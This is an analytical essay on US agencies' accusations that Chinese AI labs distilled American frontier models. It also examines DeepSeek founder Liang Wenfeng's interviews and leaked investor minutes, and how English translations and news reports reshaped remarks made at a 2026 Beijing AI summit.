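SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the advisory's signs of a distillation campaign, including groups of accounts with similar payment details and up to millions of queries on a single topic. Some of the advisory's material comes from American companies' disclosures, so it is not fully independent of the February reports. Readers can't tell how much of the rest comes from company logs and how much from intelligence.

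Some of the details are odd. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of these came out after R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also came out after the period the agencies give, late 2024 to mid-2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions. But the version of R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025 cannot have been trained on output from GPT-5, which came out that August. The list also omits o1, the reasoning model that people most often compared with R1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so using it required no fraudulent account.

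The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much the data improved the models. Denain and Wu estimate that Zhipu and MiniMax use only a small share of their compute for final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't replaced most of the two companies' research.

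The agencies also wrote that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much smaller charge than state direction. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The foreign ministry called them "groundless" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). Neither reply addressed the accounts or the volumes.

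### Does a steady lag prove copying?

It's tempting to reason that a lab that always arrives a few months after the leaders must be copying them. A lag of this kind can arise without any copying, though. Suppose the leading labs' compute quadruples every year, and better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter. The second figure is close to Amodei's guess about falling costs, and the first is only for illustration. Together they have the same effect as 16 times more compute each year. A follower with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would then trail by:

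lag = log 10 / log 16 ≈ 0.83 years

This gap is about ten months, and it stays constant as long as the follower keeps a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the real gap has been stable for much the same reason, because the difference in compute has been stable.

The length of the lag might be more informative, but nobody can use it to work out how much copying contributed. Estimates of the lag run from about two months to eight, and estimates of compute are no more certain. If distillation cut the follower's compute needs to a third, the lag would fall to about five months, but a more efficient model design that saved as much compute would have the same effect.

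There are at least three other explanations for how the labs keep up:

- **Published research.** Labs can read each other's papers, and Chinese labs have added methods of their own, such as DeepSeek's GRPO, a technique for reinforcement learning. This helps everyone who reads the papers, so Epoch AI doubts that it favours the Chinese labs enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.
- **Efficient engineering.** Chan told Congress that efficiency is more central to Chinese labs' research than to American labs', largely out of necessity. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, credited them with making attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times less complex to compute. The saving on a whole model would be smaller, because attention is only part of the work.
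- **Following is easier than leading.** Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models worked, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. A follower avoids many of the leader's dead ends, even if it never sends the leader's model a single query.

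Epoch AI considered distillation the most convincing of the explanations it examined. It found that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, the gain on a science test matched that from several times more pre-training compute, and the saving on a maths test was far larger. Across many skills, Epoch AI guessed that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also cited Lambert's point that good reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a lab has to do itself. Even on the most favourable of these accounts, distillation explains only part of how the labs keep up.

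Better evidence could narrow this down:

| Test | What would suggest that copying matters a lot | What would suggest that it matters little |
|---|---|---|
| American labs shut out resellers | The lag soon grows | The lag stays about the same |
| American labs put rare, harmless patterns into answers for suspected distillers | The patterns turn up in a Chinese open-weight model | They don't, though the lab collected the answers |
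| An independent team follows a Chinese lab's published methods without using American outputs | Its model is much worse than the lab's | Its model is about as good |
| A court case, audit or leak reveals a lab's training data | American models wrote much of the post-training data | They wrote very little of it |

Inspecting the training data would settle the most questions. Looking for the patterns is the easiest test to run, since the agencies already advise American companies to alter their answers subtly so that distillers gain less from them. But a lab could filter the patterns out, so finding none would prove little. The first test has become harder to interpret since November 2026, when the US restricted chip rentals. If the lag grows in 2027, the cause could just as easily be lost access to chips as lost access to Claude.

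### The accusers' interests

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the best evidence of distillation, and they compete with the companies they accuse. Their Chinese rivals charge far less, and customers may hesitate to buy a model with a reputation for being stolen. Gizmodo found it ironic that OpenAI, which took content from across the web without permission, complained of the same treatment. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also mentioned the copyright lawsuits against American labs. The complaint could still be true, even though it may be hypocritical. The labs also have some reason to keep quiet, because reporting distillation means admitting that their defences failed. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

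The committee wants new laws. It follows every finding in its 2026 report with a recommendation, and several recommendations name bills for Congress to pass. After the finding on distillation, it asks Congress to treat the practice as a controlled technology transfer and to have officials consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. The committee would have had little to recommend if it had found that the labs succeeded mostly through good engineering.

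Chip sellers have the opposite interest. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reports that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion from a licence rule introduced in April 2025. Export controls look futile if Chinese labs keep up through ingenuity, but if the labs are copying, the controls may be working and only need to cover access to models too. Just Security argued that copying was part of the explanation, writing that the labs' gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Beijing's talk of self-reliance suits Chinese national pride and happens to help Nvidia's case against controls.

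### Two reports for Congress

On the first page of its report, the committee calls DeepSeek a "profound threat", and it tells Congress what it should do. By contrast, Luong's March 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes China's labs as innovative under pressure, lists matters that Congress "could consider", and leaves open whether China chose its approach or adapted to a shortage of chips.

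The committee bases its most serious charge on an unpublished letter and unnamed executives. Elsewhere it relies on press reports, and at least once it goes further than the headline of the story it cites. It writes that Singapore charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the headline of the Reuters story it cites described fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. Luong relies more on public data that readers can check, such as download counts from Hugging Face, and explains how different ways of counting models change the totals.

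The committee's report would lead readers to overestimate how much anyone had proved about copying. Readers of Luong's calmer paper might not learn of the question at all, because its main text doesn't mention the distillation accusations, although Anthropic had published its report a month earlier. One of the paper's tables also wrongly states that DeepSeek built R1 on Qwen and Llama models, which DeepSeek used only for the smaller models that it distilled from R1.

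The commission did raise distillation the following month, in its *China Bulletin* (2026), which said only that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu "have also been accused" of doing it on a large scale. The next sentence predicted that DeepSeek's next model would probably use "the same methods", as though the accusation had been proved.

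## What Liang Wenfeng's interviews and leaked minutes reveal

Outsiders rely heavily on three long records of Liang Wenfeng speaking to judge what he wants from DeepSeek's models, because evidence of how the models were trained can't show this. Two are interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves, from May 2023 and July 2024. Apart from those, Liang had stayed mostly out of the public eye, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a January 2025 news report. The third is a transcript, often called the minutes, of a four-hour online meeting with investors. It spread across the Chinese internet in July 2026.

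The meeting concerned DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). A bilingual article from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, lists 20 billion yuan from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from CATL and 1 billion from the national AI fund. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's last model came out at the end of April and that the next might follow at the end of June, which fits a meeting in May.

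### Three records side by side

The journalist Lily Yu (于丽丽, 2023) published the first interview in *The Madness of High-Flyer* and interviewed Liang again a year later. The table compares the 2023 interview with ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 one and with the Chinese transcript of the investor meeting.

| Subject | Waves, 2023 | Waves, 2024 | Investor meeting, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | The goal. Language models are probably a necessary step | The goal, perhaps two, five or ten years away | The goal. The next step is continual learning |
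| Open release | DeepSeek can share most of its results | DeepSeek will not go closed | DeepSeek will stay open, probably with its strongest model too |
| Money | High-Flyer pays. Venture capitalists want quick returns | No plans to raise money in the short term | 50 billion yuan, to turn into chips as fast as possible |
| Chips | 10,000 A100s, bought mainly out of curiosity | Export bans are the real problem | About 20,000 "H-equivalents", plus 16,000 chips from Huawei |
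| The state | Not discussed | China should contribute to innovation and stop free-riding | The government won't give him a cent |

Liang named AGI as the goal on all three occasions, and his route to it became more definite. In 2024 he said that even his own company had no agreed roadmap, and he listed multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text) among DeepSeek's three main bets. By 2026 he considered the route fairly clear and multimodality only a useful component. He saw the next obstacle as continual learning, which would let a model learn a job over two months, as a new employee does. After that he expected AI that develops its own next version, and then robots, which the AI could largely develop. He thought all this would happen gradually.

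Liang's reasons for openness changed more than his policy. In 2024 he called open source a cultural act that earns respect and attracts talent. He also gave investors a business argument. DeepSeek prices its API, the paid service that lets other companies' software use its models, so that a new server pays for itself in ten months. He equated this with a sixfold profit, presumably because he expects an Nvidia chip to last five years, six times as long. Other companies can host the same model, but he said they couldn't match DeepSeek's costs at that price. He acknowledged that openness would get in the way if DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit. His commitment to open release, as he explained it to investors, therefore depends on DeepSeek running its models at a lower cost than anyone else.

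A sixfold profit is also much more than Liang described in 2024, when he told Waves that DeepSeek priced its models slightly above cost. But DeepSeek hadn't hidden the change. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's article on the minutes, notes that DeepSeek published a theoretical profit margin of 545% in February 2025.

Liang's reversal on outside funding was less sharp than some accounts suggest. The article that Sinocism carried describes the 2026 round as breaking his old principle of no fundraising and no stock market listing, but he was less absolute in the interviews. He told Yu in 2023 that he was talking to possible funders but that venture capitalists had doubts about paying for research, and in 2024 he ruled out a round only for the short term. He did turn investors away after R1 made DeepSeek famous. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* reported that he was wary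 of money that might change DeepSeek's policy of free, open models.

Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had led DeepSeek to raise money. The transcript suggests another motive, retaining staff. Liang called staff departures his biggest risk, perhaps his only one, and said the funding round had reduced it because employees now held valuable share options.

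### What he told only the investors

The most sensitive passages concern computing power. Liang said that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents", that most had arrived in the past month or two, and that it had had rather little compute the year before. This account is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' estimate for January 2025, which works out at perhaps 25,000 H100e. It could be a useful correction, but its reliability is doubtful because Liang didn't define the unit and had a reason to make the existing stock sound small, as he was explaining to investors why he needed more chips.

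He told them that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions for Chinese ones. Training one that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting the chips needed for research. He can't know the size of his competitors' unpublished models, so the 800 billion figure is presumably a guess. He also said that half of his core researchers were labelling data, because DeepSeek couldn't afford to buy as much high-quality data as American labs do.

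In a remark that bears directly on export controls, Liang said that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips (不合规的卡). He didn't say whose rules these chips broke, what type they were or how many DeepSeek had. If the transcript is accurate, this is a rare admission from a founder, but it doesn't establish how DeepSeek got any particular chip.

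The host asked the investors not to record the screen or pass on figures, especially chip numbers. Liang probably spoke more freely because he expected privacy, but he was still selling shares in his company.

### Recruits and investors

DeepSeek was hiring when Liang gave his first interview, and he used much of it to describe the people he wanted, who were passionate and had solid basic skills, with or without experience. He compared buying a computer cluster to buying a piano for a home where people are eager to play. In 2024 Waves asked how such an obscure company attracted top people, and he replied that they were drawn to the hardest problems. These interviews also worked as job advertisements, which matters when reading them for evidence of DeepSeek's strategy.

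Liang expressed many of the same ideals to investors, but he also described a commercial fallback. He expected that business customers might bring in several hundred million dollars in 2026. If the technology stopped improving altogether, he said, API sales alone could support a listed company.

Liang took little risk of putting investors off when he said profit came second, so the remark doesn't deserve extra weight on that account. Momentum Works, which publishes analysis of Asia's digital economy, reported that investors had fully subscribed the funding round and that Liang had supplied 40% of the money himself. He also said he had chosen the investors carefully for their shared interests, and they already knew what they were investing in.

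### How far to trust the transcript

The circulated Chinese text includes a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that Bloomberg hadn't verified the text either and that DeepSeek hadn't immediately replied to questions. But its sources said DeepSeek had paused its second funding round partly because the online reports frustrated Liang. That suggests the leak contained something real, though a distorted version might have annoyed him just as much.

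TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) also supports the minutes' authenticity. Published on 22 May, before the leak, it reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. A forger could have read that report, but inventing four hours of rambling technical conversation would take a lot of effort. The general message of the minutes is probably authentic, though the exact wording is much less certain.

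The text looks like speech-recognition output that someone later tidied. One investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching the level of "Office" and "MIS". These are almost certainly mistranscriptions of Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models. Momentum Works kept the words in its English excerpts and added a note saying that MILES was DeepSeek's own training framework, which turned an exchange about matching a foreign competitor into one about DeepSeek's internal tools.

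The minutes probably contain another error, in a remark that appears to be about AGI. In Momentum Works' translation, Liang says that once continual learning is solved, "general intelligence becomes easy", while building it by hand now would be tiring and need a lot of data. The Chinese text has the same term, so the mistake would be in the transcript rather than the translation. Earlier in the meeting, he had made the same argument, in the same order, about embodied intelligence, meaning robots. He was probably talking about robots again, so quoting the line as a forecast of AGI would probably misrepresent him.

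The Huawei allocation is more consistent across versions. In the Chinese text, Liang gives the figure of 16,000 chips twice and adds that it should be fine to say publicly. ChinaTalk gives the same number and identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. Momentum Works leaves the passage out, but it had said that parts of the transcript were sensitive and that it was publishing only selected questions and answers. The match shows that ChinaTalk reported the leak correctly, but it doesn't confirm the number, because both versions come from one document.

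Liang said that 16,000 of these chips were equivalent to only about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells, which would be roughly 10,000 H100s. That is reasonably close to the 8,000 implied by Epoch AI's estimate that an Ascend 950 delivers about half the performance of an H100. Liang put Huawei two years behind Nvidia, which is more optimistic than Epoch AI, which expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. He was comparing when whole systems ship and treating the four-to-one difference between chips as a separate handicap.

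His estimate of China's lag in AI is less stable, and translation doesn't explain the variation. In a single answer he said that DeepSeek was 12 months behind the US, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, then "two years" to put it simply, and finally one to two years. A journalist could accurately quote him as saying six months or two years. Momentum Works also omitted this answer. Liang called it a "narrative" (叙事), in which DeepSeek was one to two years behind but used a twentieth of the computing power. That narrative suits someone raising money to buy chips, and it shouldn't be treated as a measurement. CAISI's tests, which put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, are better evidence.

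Even the published interviews vary in translation. In 2024 Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed twice the compute because their model design and training were weaker, and double that because they used data less efficiently. In ChinaTalk's translation, he compares China's best with the best abroad. Cosmia Nebula's has "the best domestic or foreign level", which does not compare countries.

### "The government won't give me a single cent"

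This remark is the easiest in the transcript to misuse, and two possible readings of it don't fit what Liang was asked. An American who thinks Beijing directs DeepSeek could call it a lie, since the national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into the same round. Someone who thinks DeepSeek is independent could quote it as proof.

An investor asked whether DeepSeek had a model for its unusual organisation, such as Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. Liang replied that Bell Labs hadn't needed to make money, whereas DeepSeek was a company and had to think about how to survive. While explaining this, he said "政府不会给我一分钱", which Momentum Works accurately translates as "the government won't give me a single cent". He meant that he can't count on public money to cover his costs. A fund that buys shares expects something in return, so its investment doesn't contradict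 him. The investment was also less than 2% of the round.

ChinaTalk quotes Liang as saying that the government won't give DeepSeek a cent "should the company fail". The Chinese original doesn't include that condition, which narrows a general statement about funding to one about a bailout. ChinaTalk's interpretation is still sensible. It advises against taking the remark literally, given the Communist Party's power over a small lab, and suggests that Liang wanted to reassure investors that he would manage their money soundly.

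Liang was talking about money, though his exact meaning is unclear. A government can fund a company and mostly leave it alone, or use regulation or a phone call to influence one it doesn't fund.

### Checking words against costly choices

It is easy to say things without meaning them, so it helps to look for sacrifices Liang would have been less likely to make if he were insincere.

Liang's early spending on chips is good evidence that he was interested in AI research before there was an obvious market for it. Yu reported that High-Flyer put about 200 million yuan into one supercomputer and then, in 2021, a billion into another with about 10,000 A100s. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips. But he also told Yu that old Nvidia chips held their value well and that High-Flyer had sold some second-hand, so the gamble was smaller than it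 looks.

Liang invested a much larger sum, 20 billion yuan, in the 2026 round, but his motive there is less clear, because a founder who cared only about money could have done the same. The investment helped him keep control of DeepSeek, and Fan and Li reported that the round more than doubled his net worth to $36 billion.

By publishing its weights, DeepSeek gives up the fees it could have charged companies that run its models on their own machines. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them for free. If Liang is right that nobody else can host the models as cheaply, DeepSeek loses little revenue this way, and outsiders can't tell from the releases whether he is motivated by idealism or good business. If DeepSeek kept publishing its models after another company learned to run them for less, that would be stronger evidence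 of idealism.

DeepSeek's neglect of consumers is probably its most telling choice, because outsiders can see it in the products. Its app attracted a huge number of users in early 2025, and Liang told investors that he had made no effort to turn them into a business. At one point DeepSeek didn't even want to keep serving them, but they wouldn't leave. He compared the consumer market to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon further down the road. A less flattering explanation is that DeepSeek was short of chips and couldn't have served many more people anyway. Both explanations are probably true, and Liang may have started describing the neglect as a strategy only after the shortage had made it necessary.

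Outsiders can also check the supposed plan to spend 50 billion yuan in half a year against the transcript. Liang says that spending that much would be ideal but can't be done, because there aren't enough chips to buy at a reasonable price. He says that if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026, its purchasing department would have done brilliantly.

### What researchers told Western visitors

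Staff at Chinese labs were more guarded than their founders. When Western visitors asked about AGI in 2026, researchers kept giving the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to take over their own jobs. Founders of robotics companies talked about solving labour shortages. One visitor took these answers for caution, since foreigners might write down anything they heard, and the safest things to talk about were the speakers' own replacement and something useful to the state.

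That is a plausible reading, since Liang, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and MiniMax's Yan Junjie have all said publicly that they are building towards AGI, and their staff could have repeated it. But the researchers may have kept their tone modest without hiding much of the substance. Liang privately told the investors that, before robots arrived, he wanted AGI to develop the next version of his model. An AI researcher who wants AI to take over his job is describing much the same thing.

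### What his words can establish

Outsiders can reasonably conclude that Liang wants to build AGI, because he has told different audiences so for three years and has passed up easier business. But his words are a poor guide to what DeepSeek would do under pressure. He could sincerely intend to publish every model and still stop if Beijing ordered him to or if he ran short of money. He also told investors that he could push through only what his staff already agreed on, so his own wishes may not decide what DeepSeek does. His statements about DeepSeek are also not evidence of what the Chinese government or another lab intends.

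Omissions are even harder to interpret. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, and suggested that Liang might be less worried about the consequences of a race. The omission is striking because the conversation covered AI that builds its own successors. ChinaTalk had already noted, in its introduction to the 2024 interview, that DeepSeek's mission statement didn't mention safety. At the least, Liang didn't think he needed to address the subject to win over these investors.

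He may still have such worries, and DeepSeek may still do safety work. No investor raises the dangers in the transcript, but Liang was also choosing from written questions that the transcript doesn't reproduce in full. A founder raising billions has little reason to bring up a topic that could frighten his backers or attract officials' attention. Knowing what DeepSeek tests before releasing a model, and whether the results have ever delayed a release, would tell us more about how seriously it takes the risk.

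## One Beijing summit and its English versions

Liang met his investors in private, so outsiders have to work from one leaked text. Public events leave more records, and comparing them shows how much a speaker's words can change when put into English. One example is AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. There, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared American and Chinese compute and estimated the odds that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI. Foreign media widely quoted both remarks.

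Lin was on a panel with Zhipu's founder Tang Jie, the computer scientist Yang Qiang, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently become Tencent's chief AI scientist. Li Guangmi moderated. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave a talk, and DeepSeek didn't attend.

### From the stage to English readers

Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心), a technology influencer account, put a Chinese transcript online. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates it, cutting the original 40 pages by half. Quantum Bit (量子位), a trade outlet, compiled another Chinese text. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) is an English version of that text, probably machine-translated given its awkward wording. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* offers a "full transcript" of the panel but doesn't name the Chinese text it is based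 on. Video Highlight's *清华 AGI-Next 圆桌对话* summarises a video of the panel in automatically generated English notes.

Most foreigners probably read only the news reports, and the headlines conflicted on whether China was catching up with the US. Reuters ran Chen's *China is closing in on US technology lead despite constraints*, which the South African site TechCentral reprinted. China Economic Review published a digest of the same report as *Chinese researchers say tech industry catching up with US*. But Bloomberg published Liu and Huang's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*, and Semafor ran a similar headline, *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026).

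Each headline reflected one speaker's view. Yao thought it quite likely that a Chinese company would become the world's leading AI company within three to five years, if China could solve problems such as its lack of advanced chipmaking machines. Tang said that the gap might still be widening, because American labs keep most of their models closed and progress in China's open models can make its position look better than it is. Chen led with Yao's optimism and left out Tang's warning. Semafor led with the warning, left out Yao's optimism, and listed Tencent among the companies that saw only a slim chance of catching up, although Tencent's Yao was the clearest optimist on the panel.

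### Lin's two remarks

Several other reports focused on Lin, including John Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* and a news report that OODA Loop excerpted. In the table, "one to two orders of magnitude" means 10 to 100 times.

| Version | American compute compared with China's | Odds of a Chinese company leading |
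|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | "May overall exceed ours" by one to two orders of magnitude | 20%, "already very optimistic" |
| Geopolitechs | One to two orders of magnitude ahead, with no "may" | 20%, which he considers optimistic |
| Wallstreetcn, transcript | The "number of computers" may be one to two orders of magnitude larger | "About 20%" |
| Chen | "Computer infrastructure" is likely one to two orders of magnitude larger | Left out |
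| John Liu | No ratio | "Below 20 percent" |
| OODA Loop | One to two orders of magnitude larger, given as the reason for the low odds | Less than 20% |
| The Decoder | One to two orders of magnitude larger, with no "may" | Less than 20% |
| Video Highlight | Left out | Left out |

Lin's comparison of compute was a guess, but people repeated it with more certainty. Stellar Moments, a site that summarises talks, wrote that he had "put hard numbers on the disparity". Most published estimates of the American advantage are between about five and twelve times, so only the low end of his range has much support elsewhere. It also isn't clear whether Lin meant China's compute or Alibaba's when he said "ours".

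The odd references to computers may be mistranscriptions of "compute", an English word that Chinese researchers often use in the middle of a Chinese sentence.

Chen also quoted Lin as saying that Chinese labs were "relatively strapped for cash". ChinaTalk has "relatively constrained" and John Liu has "relatively stretched thin". All three could translate an idiom such as 捉襟见肘, which describes clothes too small to cover their wearer and can mean a shortage of money or anything else. But Lin was talking about compute, and a reader of the Reuters version could easily conclude that Alibaba, one of China's richest companies, couldn't afford chips.

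Lin then said that serving customers already took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others could put a huge amount into research on the next generation of models. This part of the remark is more useful because he was in a position to know how Qwen used its compute but could only estimate the national totals.

Li asked Lin how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. In ChinaTalk's version, Lin calls this a dangerous question, since people aren't supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion, and talks for a while without giving a figure. When Li asks for one, Lin checks that he means a percentage, then says 20%. Geopolitechs changed "dangerous" to "tough" and attributed Li's request to Lin, so that Lin seems to ask himself for a number. Wallstreetcn left out the questions altogether. Readers of those two versions can't tell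 that Lin improvised the estimate and gave it only when pressed.

The word "dangerous" also suggests that Lin was going against what the audience wanted to hear, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said. An analyst quoted by Semafor suggested another motive, that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. This is possible, and Li did end the panel by appealing for more compute for young researchers. But Tencent wanted chips too, and Yao still gave an optimistic answer.

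News reports changed the meaning of the 20% in several ways:

- eWeek attributed it to several speakers ("their estimates"), although it was Lin's alone.
- Wallstreetcn's introduction made it the chance of China leading the next "paradigm", meaning a new basic approach to AI, and again attributed it to several people. The transcript below the introduction contradicts both points.
- The report in OODA Loop said the odds were low "due to" the difference in compute. Lin did mention compute first, but he went on to talk about caution among wealthy Chinese investors and a missed chance to design chips and models together. When he gave the number, he put it down to "many historical factors".

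The last change matters most for policy, because it implies that more chips would greatly improve China's odds, which Lin didn't say. His 20% was the chance of a Chinese company becoming the leader, but it is easy to misread as the chance of China catching up. A company can get very close to the leader without overtaking it, so Kimi K3's strong results six months later didn't prove him wrong.

It is harder to tell from the written versions whether Lin said "20%" or "below 20%". All three transcripts have 20% or about 20%, but John Liu quoted him as saying "Below 20 percent". Liu's quotations don't seem to be strictly literal, though. He also quoted Lin as naming Anthropic among the companies investing heavily in research, while ChinaTalk, Wallstreetcn and Chen have only OpenAI and unnamed others. The difference between the two figures hardly affects the meaning, but anyone who needs the exact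 wording would have to check the recording.

### Where the longer translations disagree

The longer translations are more reliable than the news reports, but they also contradict each other. In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin says he likes how people at Google DeepMind talk about their research, while a similar passage in Geopolitechs' translation is about people from Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup. An analyst studying Qwen's contacts with American labs would identify a different company depending on which translation they read.

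Common sense can settle some disagreements between the English versions. In ChinaTalk's, Yao predicts in January 2026 that signs of AI teaching itself will appear in 2025. Chinese verbs don't have tenses, and Geopolitechs was surely right to put those signs in the past. Tang recalled a time when companies had ten thousand GPUs and universities had one or none. ChinaTalk gives this as a ten-thousand-fold difference, while Geopolitechs gives it as "a thousandfold", which seems to be a mistake. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand (万), so mistakes by a factor of ten are common.

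Cuts can also mislead. According to Geopolitechs, Lin warned that AI acting on its own initiative would pose a greater risk than harmful content, for example by throwing a bomb into a conference venue. ChinaTalk replaced this answer with an ellipsis. Someone who relied on that version could conclude that Lin ignored the dangers of AI, just as people have drawn conclusions from Liang's silence about them. The crude notes on Video Highlight mention the safety discussion, though they miss both of Lin's famous remarks.

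### The Chinese outlets behind the translations

Most Chinese outlets that cover AI labs are commercial, and how they earn money affects what they are likely to print. Caixin, a financial news group known for its investigations, relies heavily on paying subscribers. That makes it less dependent on the companies it covers, and it is usually the safest of these outlets to cite. In 2021, the internet regulator dropped Caixin from the list of sources that other Chinese sites may republish, so its articles have spread less widely since.

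36Kr, which listed on Nasdaq in 2019, makes most of its money from advertising and services to businesses. Its sub-brand Waves published Liang's two interviews, which have proved useful because DeepSeek's later decisions mostly fit what he said. LatePost is known for scoops and long interviews with tech executives, and it depends on insiders continuing to talk to it. Its scoops are best treated like other leaks until a filing or a product launch confirms them.

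TMTPost's website advertises branding, consulting and events, and has a section for government clients. An outlet that sells such services has a reason to cover potential customers favorably, though this doesn't mean any particular article is wrong.

AI trade accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app, are often the fastest source. Quantum Bit is one of the best known. These accounts publish transcripts and summaries of papers within hours. Their income comes largely from advertising and sponsored posts, which encourages sensational headlines. Their articles are hard to find from outside the app unless another site republishes them.

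Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026) is an article of this kind, republished from the WeChat account of the tech outlet GeekPark. It calculates that growth in effective compute would fall to about sixfold a year if the US froze every data centre that builders hadn't yet started. The page's title for search engines and social media says that the current wave of pauses may have this effect, without mentioning the extreme assumption. The article's figures also come largely from Western firms such as Newmark and Wood Mackenzie, so a foreign analyst who cited it as a Chinese estimate would mostly be citing Western data.

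Opinion columns carry the same risk. In June 2026, DoNews' *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, which TMTPost also ran, cited unnamed "research" that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI had published that figure in May, so quoting the column as Chinese confirmation of CAISI's result would probably count the same result twice.

Long podcasts, such as Zhang Xiaojun's interviews with AI founders, let listeners hear the questions and the hesitations that transcripts lose. But guests choose when to appear, and a founder who is launching a model or selling shares wants to get a message across.

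Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, is better for technical detail. Lab staff sometimes answer questions there about their own work. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, for example, one of its engineers explained why the team had kept DeepSeek V3's basic design and what it had changed. Outsiders could check the changes against the published weights, but they could not verify the reasons. Other answers come from anonymous users whose claims to work at a lab may be false.

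Censorship affects all of these sources, mainly by removing politics. Commercial sites generally can't get a licence for original reporting on political affairs, and the authorities can order them to delete an article. Editors also censor themselves, so an outsider seldom knows what is missing. Criticism of leaders or a government decision on AI is therefore much rarer than criticism of a product. Pessimism about the technology seems to be allowed. Lin's and Tang's warnings appeared in Chinese transcripts, and the DoNews column said domestic chips could do only odd jobs in AI training.

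### Who carries them into English

Only a few organisations regularly translate this material for a general audience, and they choose it for different purposes.

| Translator | What it chooses | How it pays for the work |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Interviews, talks and debates that bear on technology and US–China relations | Subscribers, sponsors and grants |
| ChinAI, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding | Chinese articles on AI, sometimes after readers vote on a shortlist | Voluntary subscriptions; everyone gets the same text |
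| DigiChina, at Stanford University | Laws, regulations and policy documents | University support and grants |
| CSET, at Georgetown University | Documents that matter to its analysts and to American policymakers | Philanthropy, starting with $55 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019 |
| Concordia AI, in Beijing | Chinese research and policy on AI safety | Consulting and philanthropy |

Concordia AI works closely with Chinese researchers and companies, which gives it unusual access and probably makes it more careful about criticising them. ChinaTalk's staff take part in American debates about chip policy, and what they highlight reflects their interests.

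The newsletter Geopolitechs covers both regulation and industry talks, but it doesn't always work from a full original. In another article, it relayed a summary by TMTPost (Titanium Media in English) of a 25-minute discussion among Chinese AI entrepreneurs.

Other accounts are paywalled. Trivium China's *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026) covers a March panel with the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, but only the opening is available without a subscription.

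These translators have made available a lot of material that foreigners would otherwise have missed. But because there are so few of them, their choices shape what outsiders think Chinese labs talk about. ChinaTalk's introduction to the summit highlights the passages on the gap with the US, Chinese business models and attitudes to risk. Yang Zhilin's technical talk appears only as a few short paragraphs, although someone assessing Moonshot's models might have wanted its formulas most.

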